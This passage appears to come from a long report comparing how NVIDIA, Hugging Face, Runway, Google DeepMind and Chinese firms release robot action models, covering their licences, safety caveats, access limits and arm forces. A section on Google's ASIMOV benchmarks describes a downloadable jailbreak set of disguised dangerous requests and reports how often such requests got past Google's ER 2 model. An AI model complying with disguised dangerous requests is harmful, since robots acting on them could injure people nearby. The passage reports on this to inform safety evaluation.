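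The backbone's licence also requires a firm whose product contains a Cosmos model to put "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos" on a website, in the interface or in the documentation. The definition of a "Cosmos Model" is oddly broad, covering any multimodal model that NVIDIA shares under the licence. GR00T takes images and text, so under the terms on its model card it would itself count as a Cosmos model.

Cosmos-Reason2-2B, on which N1.7 is built, is a further-trained version of Qwen3-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and NVIDIA lists Apache 2.0 alongside its own licence. Unlike Physical Intelligence, which depends on Google's terms for π0, NVIDIA wrote the restrictive conditions in N1.7 and could remove them itself.

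### Guardrails left to the user

The safety warning in NVIDIA's model cards is clearer than anything in the openpi README. On the N1 card, NVIDIA warns that it has not tested or intended the model for "mission critical applications that require functional safety". Functional safety is the engineering discipline of showing that a protective function, such as an emergency stop, will work when needed. Anyone who uses the model for such applications does so at their own risk and must first add the necessary guardrails.

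The same warning applies to N1.6, but it appears on a separate NVIDIA page, *Safety & Security*, linked near the end of the main card. The page's only use restriction is to follow the licence. Its remaining entry describes how NVIDIA limits access to datasets during development, which protects the data but not people near the robot.

For N1.7, NVIDIA makes users responsible for "implementing guardrails as well as other safety mechanisms" before deployment. It also recommends testing each component and the whole system with data from the intended use. This is sound advice, but NVIDIA gives no thresholds for force or speed and no test that a user could run.

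Some of the model card text is generic. The card for the apple-moving model warns that generated images will not blur the people in them, but that model generates motor commands and no images. The N1 card is more specific and lists poor performance in "highly dynamic environments" as a risk. A kitchen with people walking through it would be one such environment. As a remedy, NVIDIA proposes adding recordings with moving obstacles and fine-tuning the model, but does not mention a barrier or a speed limit.

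None of the documentation describes a technical guardrail that comes with the weights. The README's last step is to connect the policy to the robot's controller, so any limits on force or reach would have to be in the controller already. The Cosmos backbone doesn't supply an obvious guardrail either. NVIDIA tells its users to add their own and warns that the model can produce offensive text. The Cosmos card lists "None Known" under life-critical impact, even though it names autonomous vehicles as a use and gives "Is it safe to turn right?" as its example question.

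The guardrail clause of the 2025 licence therefore probably has no effect on GR00T at present. It ends a user's rights if they remove a guardrail "contained in the Model", and N1.7 seems to contain none. The clause also covers "any technical limitation", and a lawyer might argue that this includes whatever caution the backbone learned from its earlier training. Ordinary fine-tuning could then breach the licence by weakening that caution, which would be a strange result for a model that NVIDIA publishes for fine-tuning. The clause would probably matter only if NVIDIA began shipping real safeguards.

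Robot hardware can include safeguards that the weights lack. In June 2026 NVIDIA announced a reference humanoid for researchers, a Unitree body nearly six feet tall and weighing 150 pounds, with NVIDIA's computer and the GR00T software inside. IT-Online's *Nvidia Isaac GR00T is a reference for academic research* (2026) gives the arms' torque as up to 120 newton-metres. Half a metre from the joint, that is a push of up to 240 newtons, nearly fifty times the force at which the puzzle-building arm described earlier halts itself. The article also lists an emergency stop on the robot's remote control. Someone who downloads N1.7 for a home-made humanoid has to build their own.

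### GR00T 2 and the terms it may carry

Huang previewed a successor, GR00T N2, in the spring of 2026, with release planned for the end of the year. In November, at the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin, NVIDIA introduced GR00T 2, apparently the same project under a shorter name. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), NVIDIA's own account of the event, includes it among the company's "new open robotics technologies", and The Robot Report's *NVIDIA launches GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 at CoRL* (2026) also calls it open.

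The weights were not yet out. Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) reports that Jim Fan, who directs robotics at NVIDIA, promised to release them as open source in December 2026, together with a smaller version called Turbo and the method for transferring skills between robots. NVIDIA (2026) again promoted GR00T 2 as an open model in a press release of 1 December, but there was no sign by then that anyone could download it.

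Unlike N1.7, GR00T 2 is what NVIDIA calls a world action model. It simultaneously predicts a short video of what will happen next and the movements that would bring it about. The company reports that the model needs far less new data than earlier models. In a test of 50 unpractised tasks, the average success rate was 40% with no demonstrations of the task, 71% with one and 95% with five. Five demonstrations took less than three minutes of robot time, and fine-tuning took about 30 minutes on a single gaming graphics card.

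If outsiders can reproduce this, turning a downloaded checkpoint into a working robot will take much less labour. However, the figures overstate the model's ability. Infobae, citing TechRepublic, reports that NVIDIA chose the 50 tasks from those on which the model had already passed 80% after five demonstrations. On a harder task, wiping up a spill with a towel under a humanoid's foot, the model succeeded less than half the time.

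*Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre* (Maldonado, 2026) reported in mid-November that NVIDIA had not yet stated a licence for GR00T 2. The training data may be less of an obstacle to commercial terms than it was for N1. NVIDIA trained GR00T 2 on about 403,000 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, and it has published 100,000 of those hours under terms that allow commercial use. However, it also used 23,500 hours of recordings of remotely controlled robots, the kind of data that may have been the obstacle for N1.

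NVIDIA built GR00T 2 on Cosmos, but that doesn't settle its terms either, because NVIDIA has used more than one licence for the Cosmos family. The gated backbone of N1.7 is under the 2025 licence, while The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei* reports that Cosmos 3 came out under OpenMDW-1.1. Fan's promise of "open source" would normally imply a licence close to Apache 2.0, with no guardrail clause or list of acceptable uses.

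## Hugging Face: SmolVLA and later Apache-licensed models

In June 2025, while NVIDIA still limited GR00T to research, Hugging Face released SmolVLA, a robot model that a hobbyist could run at home. It has 450 million parameters, which take up 907 megabytes on Hugging Face's *smolvla_base* page. Hugging Face also maintains LeRobot, an open-source library for recording demonstrations, training policies and running them on cheap robots. LeRobot users upload their recordings to Hugging Face's model-sharing site, and Hugging Face used those recordings to train SmolVLA to control robots.

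Shukor and colleagues kept the model small by using only half the language model layers of SmolVLM2, a compact backbone. They left the backbone unchanged and trained only the action expert, about 100 million parameters. An ordinary laptop can run the model, though not smoothly. A user with a mid-range processor commented on the paper's Hugging Face page that it "works... kinda", with a visible pause while it calculates each chunk of actions. In *SmolVLA across 16 LeRobot datasets and 4 embodiments*, Twu31 reports training sixteen versions entirely on a MacBook. Hugging Face used far more computing for the original project, about 30,000 GPU hours.

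SmolVLA performed well for its size on the SO-100, the cheap arm that users had recorded their demonstrations on. Shukor and colleagues fine-tuned SmolVLA and π0 on three tasks with coloured cubes. SmolVLA averaged 78.3% and π0 61.7%, although π0 scored 100% to SmolVLA's 75% on the simplest task, putting a cube in a box. The comparison favours SmolVLA because it had already trained on that make of arm. Training on the shared recordings raised SmolVLA's average from 51.7% to 78.3%, so amateur demonstrations are valuable training data.

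Shukor and colleagues also argue for openness more fully than Physical Intelligence or NVIDIA does. They object that many developers share only weights, not training details, and they believe robotics needs recipes other people can reproduce. They criticise even OpenVLA for requiring large computers and expensive robots. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in openness, since its site becomes more valuable as people upload more models and data.

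### Public data and a late licence

NVIDIA's staff said the licences on GR00T's pretraining data were the reason for the ban on commercial use. Hugging Face avoided that problem by training SmolVLA on recordings that were already public on its own site. Shukor and colleagues name the datasets in an appendix, so anyone can look up the terms of each one, which nobody outside NVIDIA could do for GR00T N1.

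It is less clear whether Hugging Face checked those terms itself. Shukor and colleagues chose the 481 datasets by robot type, number of episodes, overall quality and frame coverage, and don't list licence as a criterion. Some uploaders may have forbidden commercial use or stated no terms. As with OpenVLA, it is uncertain whether such terms bind someone who uses only the weights. Hugging Face also used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL to rewrite vague task labels such as "Hold" and "Up", which adds another licence to check.

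Hugging Face was slow to state a licence for the SmolVLA weights. The early model card from Shukor and colleagues had no licence field, and the official file list still contained no licence file in September 2025. In *Open source License info*, hongjianfan wanted to fine-tune the model for a conference demonstration, could not find any licence terms and asked Hugging Face to add them. By April 2026 the model had an Apache 2.0 tag, according to Mixpeek's *smolvla_base*, a third-party listing.

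The gap mattered because publishing a file does not by itself give other people permission to reuse it. A careful company would have had to wait or ask, even though Hugging Face clearly wanted people to use the model. Apache 2.0 gives that permission for the weights and does not forbid particular uses. Researchers have continued to build on the model, and *SmolVLA-MoE* (2026) describes an October 2026 version meant to handle several tasks more efficiently.

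### Safety caveats in the paper, model card and library

Shukor and colleagues list seven limitations of SmolVLA, including the small dataset, the single type of robot and the difficulty of longer tasks. All seven concern performance, and none covers risks to people within the arm's reach or deliberate misuse.

The SmolVLA paper lists the model's backbone as a limitation. The backbone learned mainly from reading documents and recognising text in images, and the paper expresses doubt that it is the best choice for real-world robots. This limitation also affects safety, because a backbone with that training may be poor at recognising that a pan is hot or that a child is too close. The paper does not make this connection or report a test of it.

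The later model card is just as brief. *SmolVLA (LeRobot)*, a copy uploaded by the user yrrhall, gives the intended use as a "base model to fine tune on your specific use case". It has no warning, excluded uses or advice on guardrails, so it contains less about safety than NVIDIA's cards for GR00T.

Hugging Face's *SO-101*, the official guide to building the newer version of the arm, covers motors, screws, cables and calibration. It includes advice to check the cabling at every step, which protects the electronics, but no advice to keep one's face away from the moving arm or to fit a switch that cuts the power.

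LeRobot's code includes a safety setting that limits how far each motor may turn per command. A comment headed "FOR SAFETY, READ THIS" explains it in an older copy of the code hosted by D-Robotics. The default for the two-armed ALOHA robot is 5 degrees. In another configuration, shown in D-Robotics' *Add safety limits on relative action target (#373)*, the limit is off until the user enters a number. *Teleoperation*, a LeRobot guide from the robot maker Trossen Robotics, tells users to set the limit to 5 for their first session and warns that movement may become less smooth.

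This limit protects against a sudden jump, for example when a badly scaled model outputs an absurd angle. It does much less to slow the arm down, because at 30 commands a second, a cap of 5 degrees still allows 150 degrees a second. It also doesn't limit force. The SO-101 guide doesn't mention the setting.

### What a $100 arm can do to a person

Hugging Face developed the SO-101 with The Robot Studio, a French robotics company. heise online's *Hugging Face reveals construction plans for 100-dollar AI robot arm* gives a starting price of $100 and up to $500 for better-equipped or assembled versions. Halfacree's *Hugging Face Launches the SO-101, an Upgraded Low-Cost 3D-Printable Autonomous Robot Arm* reports Hugging Face's estimate of about $130 for the parts that cannot be 3D-printed. Users who want to record demonstrations usually build a second arm, which they move by hand to steer the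 first.

The arm's strength depends on its motors. *SO-ARM100/101*, a page by the kit maker Waveshare, lists a stall torque of 30 kg·cm for the SO-101, or about 2.9 newton-metres. Stall torque is the twisting force at which a motor can turn no further. Dividing it by the distance from the motor's axle gives the force at that point, which is about 6 newtons at half a metre.

| | SO-100 | SO-101 |
|---|---|---|
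| Stall torque (Waveshare) | 19.5 kg·cm | 30 kg·cm |
| Sideways push, 50 cm from the axle | about 4 newtons | about 6 newtons |
| Squeeze, 5 cm from the gripper's axle | about 38 newtons | about 59 newtons |

These forces are rough upper estimates that ignore friction. Robotics Center's vendor specification, *SO-101*, lists a stall torque of only 15 kg·cm, which would halve the figures for that arm. It also lists a payload of about 500 grams, while the same vendor's *Quickstart* lists 250 grams. Both could be right, because an outstretched arm uses much of its strength to hold up its own weight of 800 grams.

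At full stretch, the SO-101 pushes with a force about equal to the weight of a half-litre bottle of water. NVIDIA's reference humanoid could push about forty times harder at the same distance. The SO-101's gripper is more of a concern, since 59 newtons on a fingertip is like a 6-kilogram weight resting on it. That would hurt and might bruise, but probably wouldn't break an adult's finger. The plastic claw could also injure an eye if it were moving fast.

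The object a robot arm holds can matter far more for safety than the arm's strength. Judging by their names, the datasets behind SmolVLA include soldering, flipping food on a barbecue, pouring coffee, using a screwdriver and feeding someone an orange. A soldering iron burns skin at almost any force, and an arm that feeds a person has to come close to their face.

SmolVLA is also not limited to small robot arms. Shukor and colleagues fine-tuned it for simulated versions of two larger laboratory arms, and Twu31's sixteen versions cover four embodiments. The low forces in the table are properties of the SO-100 and SO-101, so a user who connects the model to a stronger robot loses the protection of those low forces.

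### Praxis-1 and the case for American openness

Other American developers released robot models on open terms in 2026. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, released MolmoAct 2 in May, and the start-up Perceptron released Isaac 0.5 in August. In November, Runway, a company known for video generation, released a much larger model, Praxis-1.

Praxis-1 has 27 billion parameters, 60 times as many as SmolVLA. Like GR00T 2, it is a world action model. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) announces the release of the weights and the code for running and fine-tuning the model under Apache 2.0, and explicitly permits commercial use. Runway does not list the training data as part of the release, as Hugging Face did for SmolVLA.

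Runway had first given the model to selected partners in September. They ran it on a legged humanoid, an industrial arm and a two-armed warehouse robot, all of which can hit much harder than an SO-101. One partner was Ultra, which also uses Physical Intelligence's models to pack orders. Customers like Ultra can therefore choose between a hosted model and one they run on their own computers.

Runway's main stated reason for releasing the weights is to support American leadership in physical AI (AI that acts through machines). It argues that this leadership depends on investment in hardware and software, and on American models becoming more open and working together better. It adds that hardware makers can run, inspect and adapt an open model on their own terms. NVIDIA makes a similar argument. In July, Huang promoted an open letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which more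 than 200 companies and organisations signed, according to NVIDIA's blog.

Runway's argument is reasonable if leadership means that robot makers around the world build on American models. Runway does not define leadership, but its emphasis on interoperability suggests this meaning. The argument fails if leadership means keeping an advantage to oneself, because Apache 2.0 gives robot makers in Shenzhen and Texas the same rights. Chinese developers also publish open robot models, so an American company that withheld its weights might lose users to them.

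Runway's announcement contains no safety statement. The company claims the highest score of any world action model on one NVIDIA benchmark, at 46.2%, but does not describe what the robot does when it fails. It offers to help customers plan deployments but gives no advice on force limits, testing or keeping people away from the robot. Runway could presumably have written such advice, since it has already worked with partners on three kinds of robot.

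### NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face

Developers can download GR00T, SmolVLA and Praxis-1 from Hugging Face, along with a version of π0.5 that works with LeRobot. On 3 September 2026 NVIDIA announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* reports that this total includes about $1 billion in shares to retain employees, and that the parties expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027.

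Estrada (2026) puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of roughly $150 million, and concludes that NVIDIA is paying mainly for the company's central position in open AI. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) says that cheaper models and cloud computing would leave more of the profit to chip sellers.

In the announcement, Jensen Huang made several promises about the site:

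- It will support open models from every developer.
- Nobody will need NVIDIA's chips to build on it or deploy models through it.
- It will continue to support other companies' clouds and processors.

If NVIDIA keeps these promises, little will change for people who download robot models. But Huang made them in a blog post, without saying how long they would last or who could enforce them. NVIDIA would also own LeRobot and SmolVLA while developing GR00T, which competes with many of the models on the site. It could favour its own products without removing anyone else's, for example through default settings, tutorials and search rankings. Axios also suggests watching whether NVIDIA steers developers towards its own products.

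Runway's release gives some idea of how this might look, although Runway chose the arrangement itself. Praxis-1 is free to use and modify, but Runway lists only NVIDIA hardware as running the model "out of the box" and directs developers to tutorials for NVIDIA's training software. A robot maker using another company's chip has the same legal rights but probably more work to do.

The licences limit what a new owner could withdraw. Apache 2.0 is irrevocable for users who comply with it, so anyone with a copy of Praxis-1 could keep using it and host it elsewhere if NVIDIA removed the page. A new owner could control new downloads more easily. NVIDIA already makes people register before downloading GR00T's backbone from Hugging Face, and a site owner could require the same for other robot models or add a safety notice to their pages. Huang mentions safety among the things NVIDIA can help the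 site improve, but gives no details and does not mention robots.

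## Google DeepMind: tester-only access to Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind chooses who gets access to the Gemini Robotics action models, a much stricter limit than NVIDIA's requirement that people register before downloading the backbone of GR00T. Any developer can use Google's current embodied reasoning (ER) model, which plans a robot's tasks, through its API.

### Who can use which model

| Date | Model | Type | Who can use it |
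|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Gemini Robotics | Action | Partners, starting with Apptronik |
| March 2025 | Gemini Robotics-ER | Reasoning | Selected trusted testers |
| June 2025 | Gemini Robotics On-Device | Action, runs on the robot | Trusted testers |
| September 2025 | Gemini Robotics 1.5 | Action | Select partners |
| September 2025 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Reasoning | Any developer |
| July 2026 | Gemini Robotics 2 | Action, controls whole humanoids | Early-access partners |
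| July 2026 | Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | Action, runs on the robot | Trusted testers |
| July 2026 | Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Reasoning | Any developer |
| November 2026 | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Action, runs in the cloud | Robotics partners |

Google also announced a reasoning model in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (April 2026). ER 2 replaced it three months later, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*.

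At first, only selected testers had access to Google DeepMind's reasoning models. *Google deepmind gemini robotics ai models*, a copy of a report in The Verge, names Agile Robots, Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics among them. Six months later, Google DeepMind (2025) opened ER 1.5 to all developers, but it has kept the action models restricted for 20 months.

More than 60 testers were working with the system around the time of the ER 1.5 release, according to Briefly's *DeepMind Release Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 for Embodied Reasoning*, a machine-written summary.

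Google DeepMind doesn't explain how "trusted testers" differ from "early-access partners". Carolina Parada, its head of robotics, offered both new action models to early-access partners in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026), but the company's product page lists the status of On-Device 2 as "Trusted testers". A robot maker with a signed partnership probably gets newer models and more help than a laboratory that joins through the waitlist.

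The latest release, Gemini Robotics 2.5, fits that guess. Parada introduced it in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) as the company's most capable VLA. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* names Agile Robots, Apptronik and Boston Dynamics among the partners that have it. Google DeepMind did not give a price or a date for general access, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026).

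### The stated reason for limiting On-Device

Gemini Robotics On-Device runs entirely on the robot and was the first Gemini action model that outsiders could fine-tune. In *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (2025), Parada wrote that Google DeepMind was "initially" releasing it to a select group to understand its "usage and safety profile" and gather feedback.

This is a good reason to start with a small group of testers. A laboratory cannot predict every task that outsiders will attempt, and if one tester reports a fault, the company can still warn the others. But the word "initially" implied that wider access would follow. Thirteen months later Google DeepMind released On-Device 2 to trusted testers only, and it does not appear to have said what test result or date would end the restriction.

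Google DeepMind's Responsible Development & Innovation team analyses the effects each Gemini Robotics model could have and advises on reducing the risks. The company's Responsibility & Safety Council then reviews those assessments and gives the developers feedback. Parada did not publish the assessments with the announcement or say whether the council can stop a release.

According to the On-Device 2 model card, Google DeepMind tracked, on particular robots, collision rates, movement quality and how well the model handled unfamiliar situations, but the card contains no results for these tests. Most of the testing used standing two-armed robots, so the company puts the risks of robots that walk or drive outside the card's scope.

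The two On-Device cards also differ on deliberate misuse. The 2025 card lists it as a risk, including new ways of jailbreaking robot models, which means wording a command to get round a model's safety training. The 2026 card does not mention misuse. It correctly notes that the model poses little risk of producing harmful text because it outputs only physical actions, but those actions are the main way a robot could hurt someone.

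### The safety layers that testers must add

Google DeepMind compares its safeguards to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but together stop most accidents. An On-Device tester receives the action model and has to supply most of the other safeguards.

Parada told Whitwam (2025), in *Google's new robotics AI can run without the cloud*, that the complete system combines the VLA with a reasoning model and a low-level controller. Whitwam pointed out that On-Device is "just a VLA" and that developers would have to build in safety themselves.

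The Decoder's *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini On-Device* instead reports that the system comes with several safety layers that check commands for hazards. Parada's announcement supports Whitwam. She wrote that Google DeepMind handles semantic safety with the Live API, a hosted Gemini service, and physical safety with separate controllers. Neither is part of the action model.

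Google DeepMind advises testers to copy this arrangement, but the advice suits On-Device badly because the company designed the model for robots with a poor connection or none, and the Live API needs a connection. A warehouse that chose On-Device to keep its camera images in the building would have to send them to Google to use the Live API. Without the API, it would have no check on dangerous requests unless it found another model that could run locally.

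For On-Device 2, Google DeepMind recommends an embodied reasoning model for this check. The company reports that ER 2 can detect an approaching person and bring the robot to a safe stop. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* adds that the robot resumes only when the area is empty. But Google distributes ER 2 through an API, so an offline robot could not use it.

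Another difficulty is that Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids using the company's robotics models for safety-critical work. Its examples include healthcare, transportation, and other areas where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. A tester who relies on ER 2 to keep a strong robot arm away from a bystander is arguably breaking this rule. Google DeepMind probably means that nobody should rely on the model alone, but it hasn't said so.

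### The ASIMOV benchmarks

Google DeepMind also recommends that testers evaluate the whole system on its semantic safety benchmark and carry out red-teaming, which means attacking the system to find its weaknesses. The company named the benchmark ASIMOV, after the science-fiction writer, and has since extended it:

- Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, present ASIMOV-2.0, which tests common-sense knowledge of physical danger, such as whether a box is too heavy to lift.
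- ASIMOV-Agentic, from July 2026, tests whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.
- ASIMOV-Jailbreak, from November 2026, contains dangerous requests in disguise. Anyone can download it, including people who use π0 or SmolVLA.

The jailbreak results matter to On-Device testers because they cover ER 2, the newest of the reasoning models that Google DeepMind recommends to them. Infobae reports that ER 2 resisted 82% of the attempts and that Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest general model, resisted 99.5%. UA.News gives 73.5% and 98.8% for a set of 1,500 prompts. Both sets of figures come from Google DeepMind, and neither article explains the difference. By either set, roughly a fifth or a quarter of the disguised requests got past ER 2.

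A tester cannot run these benchmarks on On-Device alone, because the model outputs only movements. It cannot explain, for example, why a child should not hold a hot cup, so the tester first has to add a model that can. Google DeepMind recommends the benchmarks but appears to set no minimum score for testers.

Google DeepMind has so far shared its newest safety work with partners. Gemini Robotics 2.5 includes a method that reviews the robot's reasoning while it acts. According to Infobae, the company found that safe task completion rose by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby.

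### From the waitlist to an offline robot

The documentation for Google DeepMind's *Safari SDK*, the toolkit for the Gemini Robotics models, describes most of what a tester does. For example, a firm might want a two-armed robot to zip up lunch boxes, one of the tasks in Google DeepMind's tests.

1. The firm joins the waitlist. There, Google DeepMind warns that it has not tested the models on every make of robot and that using them safely is the applicant's responsibility.
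2. It installs the toolkit. Anyone can do this and read the code, but most functions work only for approved testers.
3. An engineer steers the arms through the task 50 to 100 times, and the toolkit logs the camera images and movements.
4. The firm uploads the recordings to Google's platform and requests a training job by giving a task and a range of dates.
5. When the job is finished, the firm downloads the fine-tuned checkpoint.
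6. It tests the model in a simulator and then on the robot, which no longer needs a network connection.

With openpi, users can fine-tune π0 on their own graphics card and keep their recordings private. The Gemini Robotics toolkit's training command works through Google's platform, which saves a firm from buying hardware but gives Google footage of the firm's workplace.

Gemini Robotics On-Device would still be unreliable after fine-tuning. Google DeepMind fine-tuned it on seven tasks, including the lunch box task, with fewer than 100 demonstrations, and it succeeded about 68% of the time. The larger cloud model reached 80%, and the best earlier on-device model reached about 53%. The Decoder reports a 63% success rate for familiar tasks on a Franka industrial robot.

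On-Device 2 learns faster than the original On-Device. On a Dexmate robot, its success rate rose from 24.4% to 75.6% as Google DeepMind added training data, while the original reached 33.3%. About a quarter of the attempts still failed, so the firm would want a person nearby and a controller that limits the arms' force.

### What Google can see, forbid and take back

Google has less control once the firm has downloaded its checkpoint. Before that, Google holds the recordings and the record of the training job, so it can see what the firm is trying to do, and it could presumably refuse to run the job. After the download, the robot works without a network connection, and the toolkit's documentation lists no command that would let Google monitor a robot or lock or delete a checkpoint. Google would probably never find out if the firm gave its lunch-box robot a dangerous instruction.

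Google can again monitor some of the firm's use if the firm connects the robot to the Live API. Under its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2025), Google logs paying customers' prompts and responses for a limited time to detect prohibited uses. On unpaid services, Google can use the content to improve its products, and human reviewers may read it.

It is harder to establish what Google forbids testers to do, because their agreement does not appear to be public. Google's terms for related services suggest what it might contain, though none of them clearly covers an action model on someone else's robot:

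- The 2025 API terms forbid developing competing models, extracting weights, bypassing safety features and using the service in clinical practice.
- Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* allow only evaluation and testing unless Google agrees otherwise. Google exempts ER 2 from that limit on its enterprise platform, but the list of exemptions does not include the action models.
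- In the terms for a different tester programme, Google Cloud (2024) takes the right to use testers' data to improve its services and owns the improvements.

If the robotics agreement resembles these, the firm could experiment with its lunch-box robot but not sell it, and Google could keep what it learns from the recordings. Google's terms for the reasoning models have moved towards commercial use. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) barred production use of any service marked as a preview, and the 2025 version omits that sentence.

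Google can presumably end a tester's membership, which would stop further training jobs and downloads, but it has no documented way to reach a file already on the robot. It could demand that the tester delete the file, and a tester hoping to receive the next model would have a strong reason to comply. Google would know whom to ask, unlike Physical Intelligence, which does not know who most of its π0 users are.

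The restriction therefore depends mostly on Google choosing reliable testers. It would not stop a tester's employee from copying the checkpoint and putting it online, and each new tester adds a place where that could happen. Google keeps much firmer control of Gemini Robotics 2.5, which runs on its cloud servers, according to UA.News. If a partner misused that model, Google could cut off the partner's access.

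### Safety and commercial reasons for the restriction

Google DeepMind has cited safety as the reason for its caution. *Google DeepMind's optimized AI model runs directly on robots*, a copy of a report in The Verge, says Google limited access to On-Device while it worked to reduce safety risks. Parada later told Wired that the safety question was "even more pressing" because robots were entering more kinds of situations, according to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*.

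The pattern of releases partly supports this. Google has opened the reasoning models, which can recognise a dangerous request, and restricted the action models, which cannot refuse one in words. Google's best results also give reason for caution. Apptronik's humanoid, running Gemini Robotics 2.5, sorted metal brackets into trays at Mercedes-Benz factories in Hungary and Germany with 96% success. Kanishka Rao, a director at Google DeepMind, said that closing the remaining gap would be difficult, according to UA.News. A misplaced bracket is a nuisance, but a similar failure with a pan of hot oil in a home kitchen could cause a serious injury.

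Safety is a weaker explanation for why Google restricts its cloud models too. If its main concern were losing control of the weights, it could offer Gemini Robotics 2.5 to any developer and cut off those who misused it. Google may reasonably think that an unreliable robot is dangerous wherever the model runs, since logging an accident does not undo the harm. But Google also leaves most of the safety work to its On-Device testers, and it has not published its criteria for choosing them.

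Google also has commercial reasons to limit access, since its partners are building products around the models. Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was working with Apptronik on the next generation of humanoids. *Google and Boston Dynamics teams team up* describes plans to put Gemini on Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid and Spot robot dog, and to test Atlas in Hyundai factories. Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said the models improved greatly within a few weeks of extra training and then lost very little performance in the Mercedes-Benz factories. Such a model is worth more to Apptronik if its competitors cannot download it.

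Google wrote in *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* that real uses from its tester programme had inspired some of its internal benchmarks. Physical Intelligence hoped for similar feedback from openpi, so a company can learn from users without restricting its model. But Google's testers upload recordings to Google's platform, whereas openpi users can keep theirs to themselves.

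Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models and built On-Device on Gemma, but it withholds what it added, mainly the training on robot data. That training enables the model to move an arm and therefore to hurt someone. It is also the expensive part and the one a competitor would most like to copy, so safety and commercial interest could each explain the decision.

Safety probably justified starting with a small group of testers in 2025. Business interests probably help explain why the restriction has lasted, but this is an inference, since nobody at Google appears to have given a commercial reason for it. Google could strengthen its safety case by publishing what it has learned from testers, or by stating the collision rate or ASIMOV score at which it would release On-Device more widely.

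## Chinese open robot models and Western security concerns

Google shares its robot action models only with chosen partners, but several Chinese companies let anyone download theirs. On 5 August 2026, Xiaomi released a vision-language-action model called Xiaomi-Robotics-1. Eight days earlier, an American regulator had barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots from the US market, citing the risks of spying and remote control. The ban applies to the robots themselves, so an American company can still download Xiaomi's model and run it on a US-built robot.

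### What the companies have published

X Square Robot, a company in Shenzhen, released its own VLA, Wall-OSS-0.5, in May 2026.

| | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Wall-OSS-0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 5 August 2026 | 28 May 2026 |
| Published | Weights, and code for post-training, deployment and benchmark tests | Weights, training code, training recipes and optimizer code |
| Main training data | 100,000 hours of recordings, kept private | Own recordings, public robot datasets and 90 million multimodal samples; not among the released items |
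| Licence | Apache | Not named in the announcement |
| Use restrictions and safety caveats | None on the project page | None in the announcement |

Xiaomi (2026) trained its model in two stages. The first used 100,000 hours of household, commercial and industrial tasks that people recorded with UMI devices, hand-held grippers that capture movements without a robot. The second adapted the model to real robots, partly with more than 7,200 hours of recordings from robots in people's homes. According to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), the release starts at the second stage. As with π0, outsiders can therefore adapt the model but cannot repeat its training.

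Xiaomi and X Square Robot both report beating π0.5, the newest model Physical Intelligence has released openly. With under 10 hours of demonstrations per task, Xiaomi's model succeeded 75% of the time on four jobs, such as refilling a printer, against 40% for π0.5. X Square Robot (2026) reports a lead of 17.5 points after fine-tuning on 15 tasks. The developers ran these tests themselves, and the models are far from reliable. Xiaomi's model has the best score on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark, with a success rate of only 13.9%. But if the comparisons hold up elsewhere, a robot builder looking for the strongest open model will have good reason to choose a Chinese one.

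Neither company gives a parameter count in its announcement. Xiaomi's earlier VLA, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, has 5 billion parameters according to its Hugging Face page, somewhat more than π0. Unitree, AgiBot and Ant Group have also published robot models, called UnifoLM, GO-1 and LingBot-VLA respectively.

Xiaomi's model, like openpi and Praxis-1, comes without safety advice. The omission matters more for Xiaomi's model because the company describes it as ready to use "out-of-the-box" in unfamiliar homes, so users may skip the weeks of testing that fine-tuning would require.

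### Why they publish

X Square Robot says it wants to give researchers a reproducible foundation and support work towards general-purpose robots. It also wanted to show that pretraining alone produces useful behaviour. Xiaomi doesn't explain its decision on the project page. Its commercial interest may resemble NVIDIA's, since a company that sells devices can gain from software that makes them more useful.

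Unitree's interest in releasing open models is easier to see, because a free model for its robots gives people a reason to buy them. Many laboratories use Unitree robots. Alden argues in *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* that American researchers rely on them because no other commercially available humanoid has an open development platform.

The Chinese government also encourages openness. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for support for open-source AI communities in its "AI Plus" plan, though this doesn't show that any particular company published its weights because officials wanted it to. Global Times' *Proposal by some US lawmakers to ban govt use of Chinese humanoid* reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an American advisory body, believes China's open-source AI has created a "self-reinforcing competitive advantage" that could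 extend to robots. American developers such as Runway cite this worry when they publish their own weights.

### American measures and where they stand

Lawmakers wrote to the Pentagon in December 2025 asking it to add Unitree to its list of companies that work with China's military. The Pentagon did so on 8 June 2026. Several bills and one regulation were already under way or came later.

| Measure | Effect | Status |
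|---|---|---|
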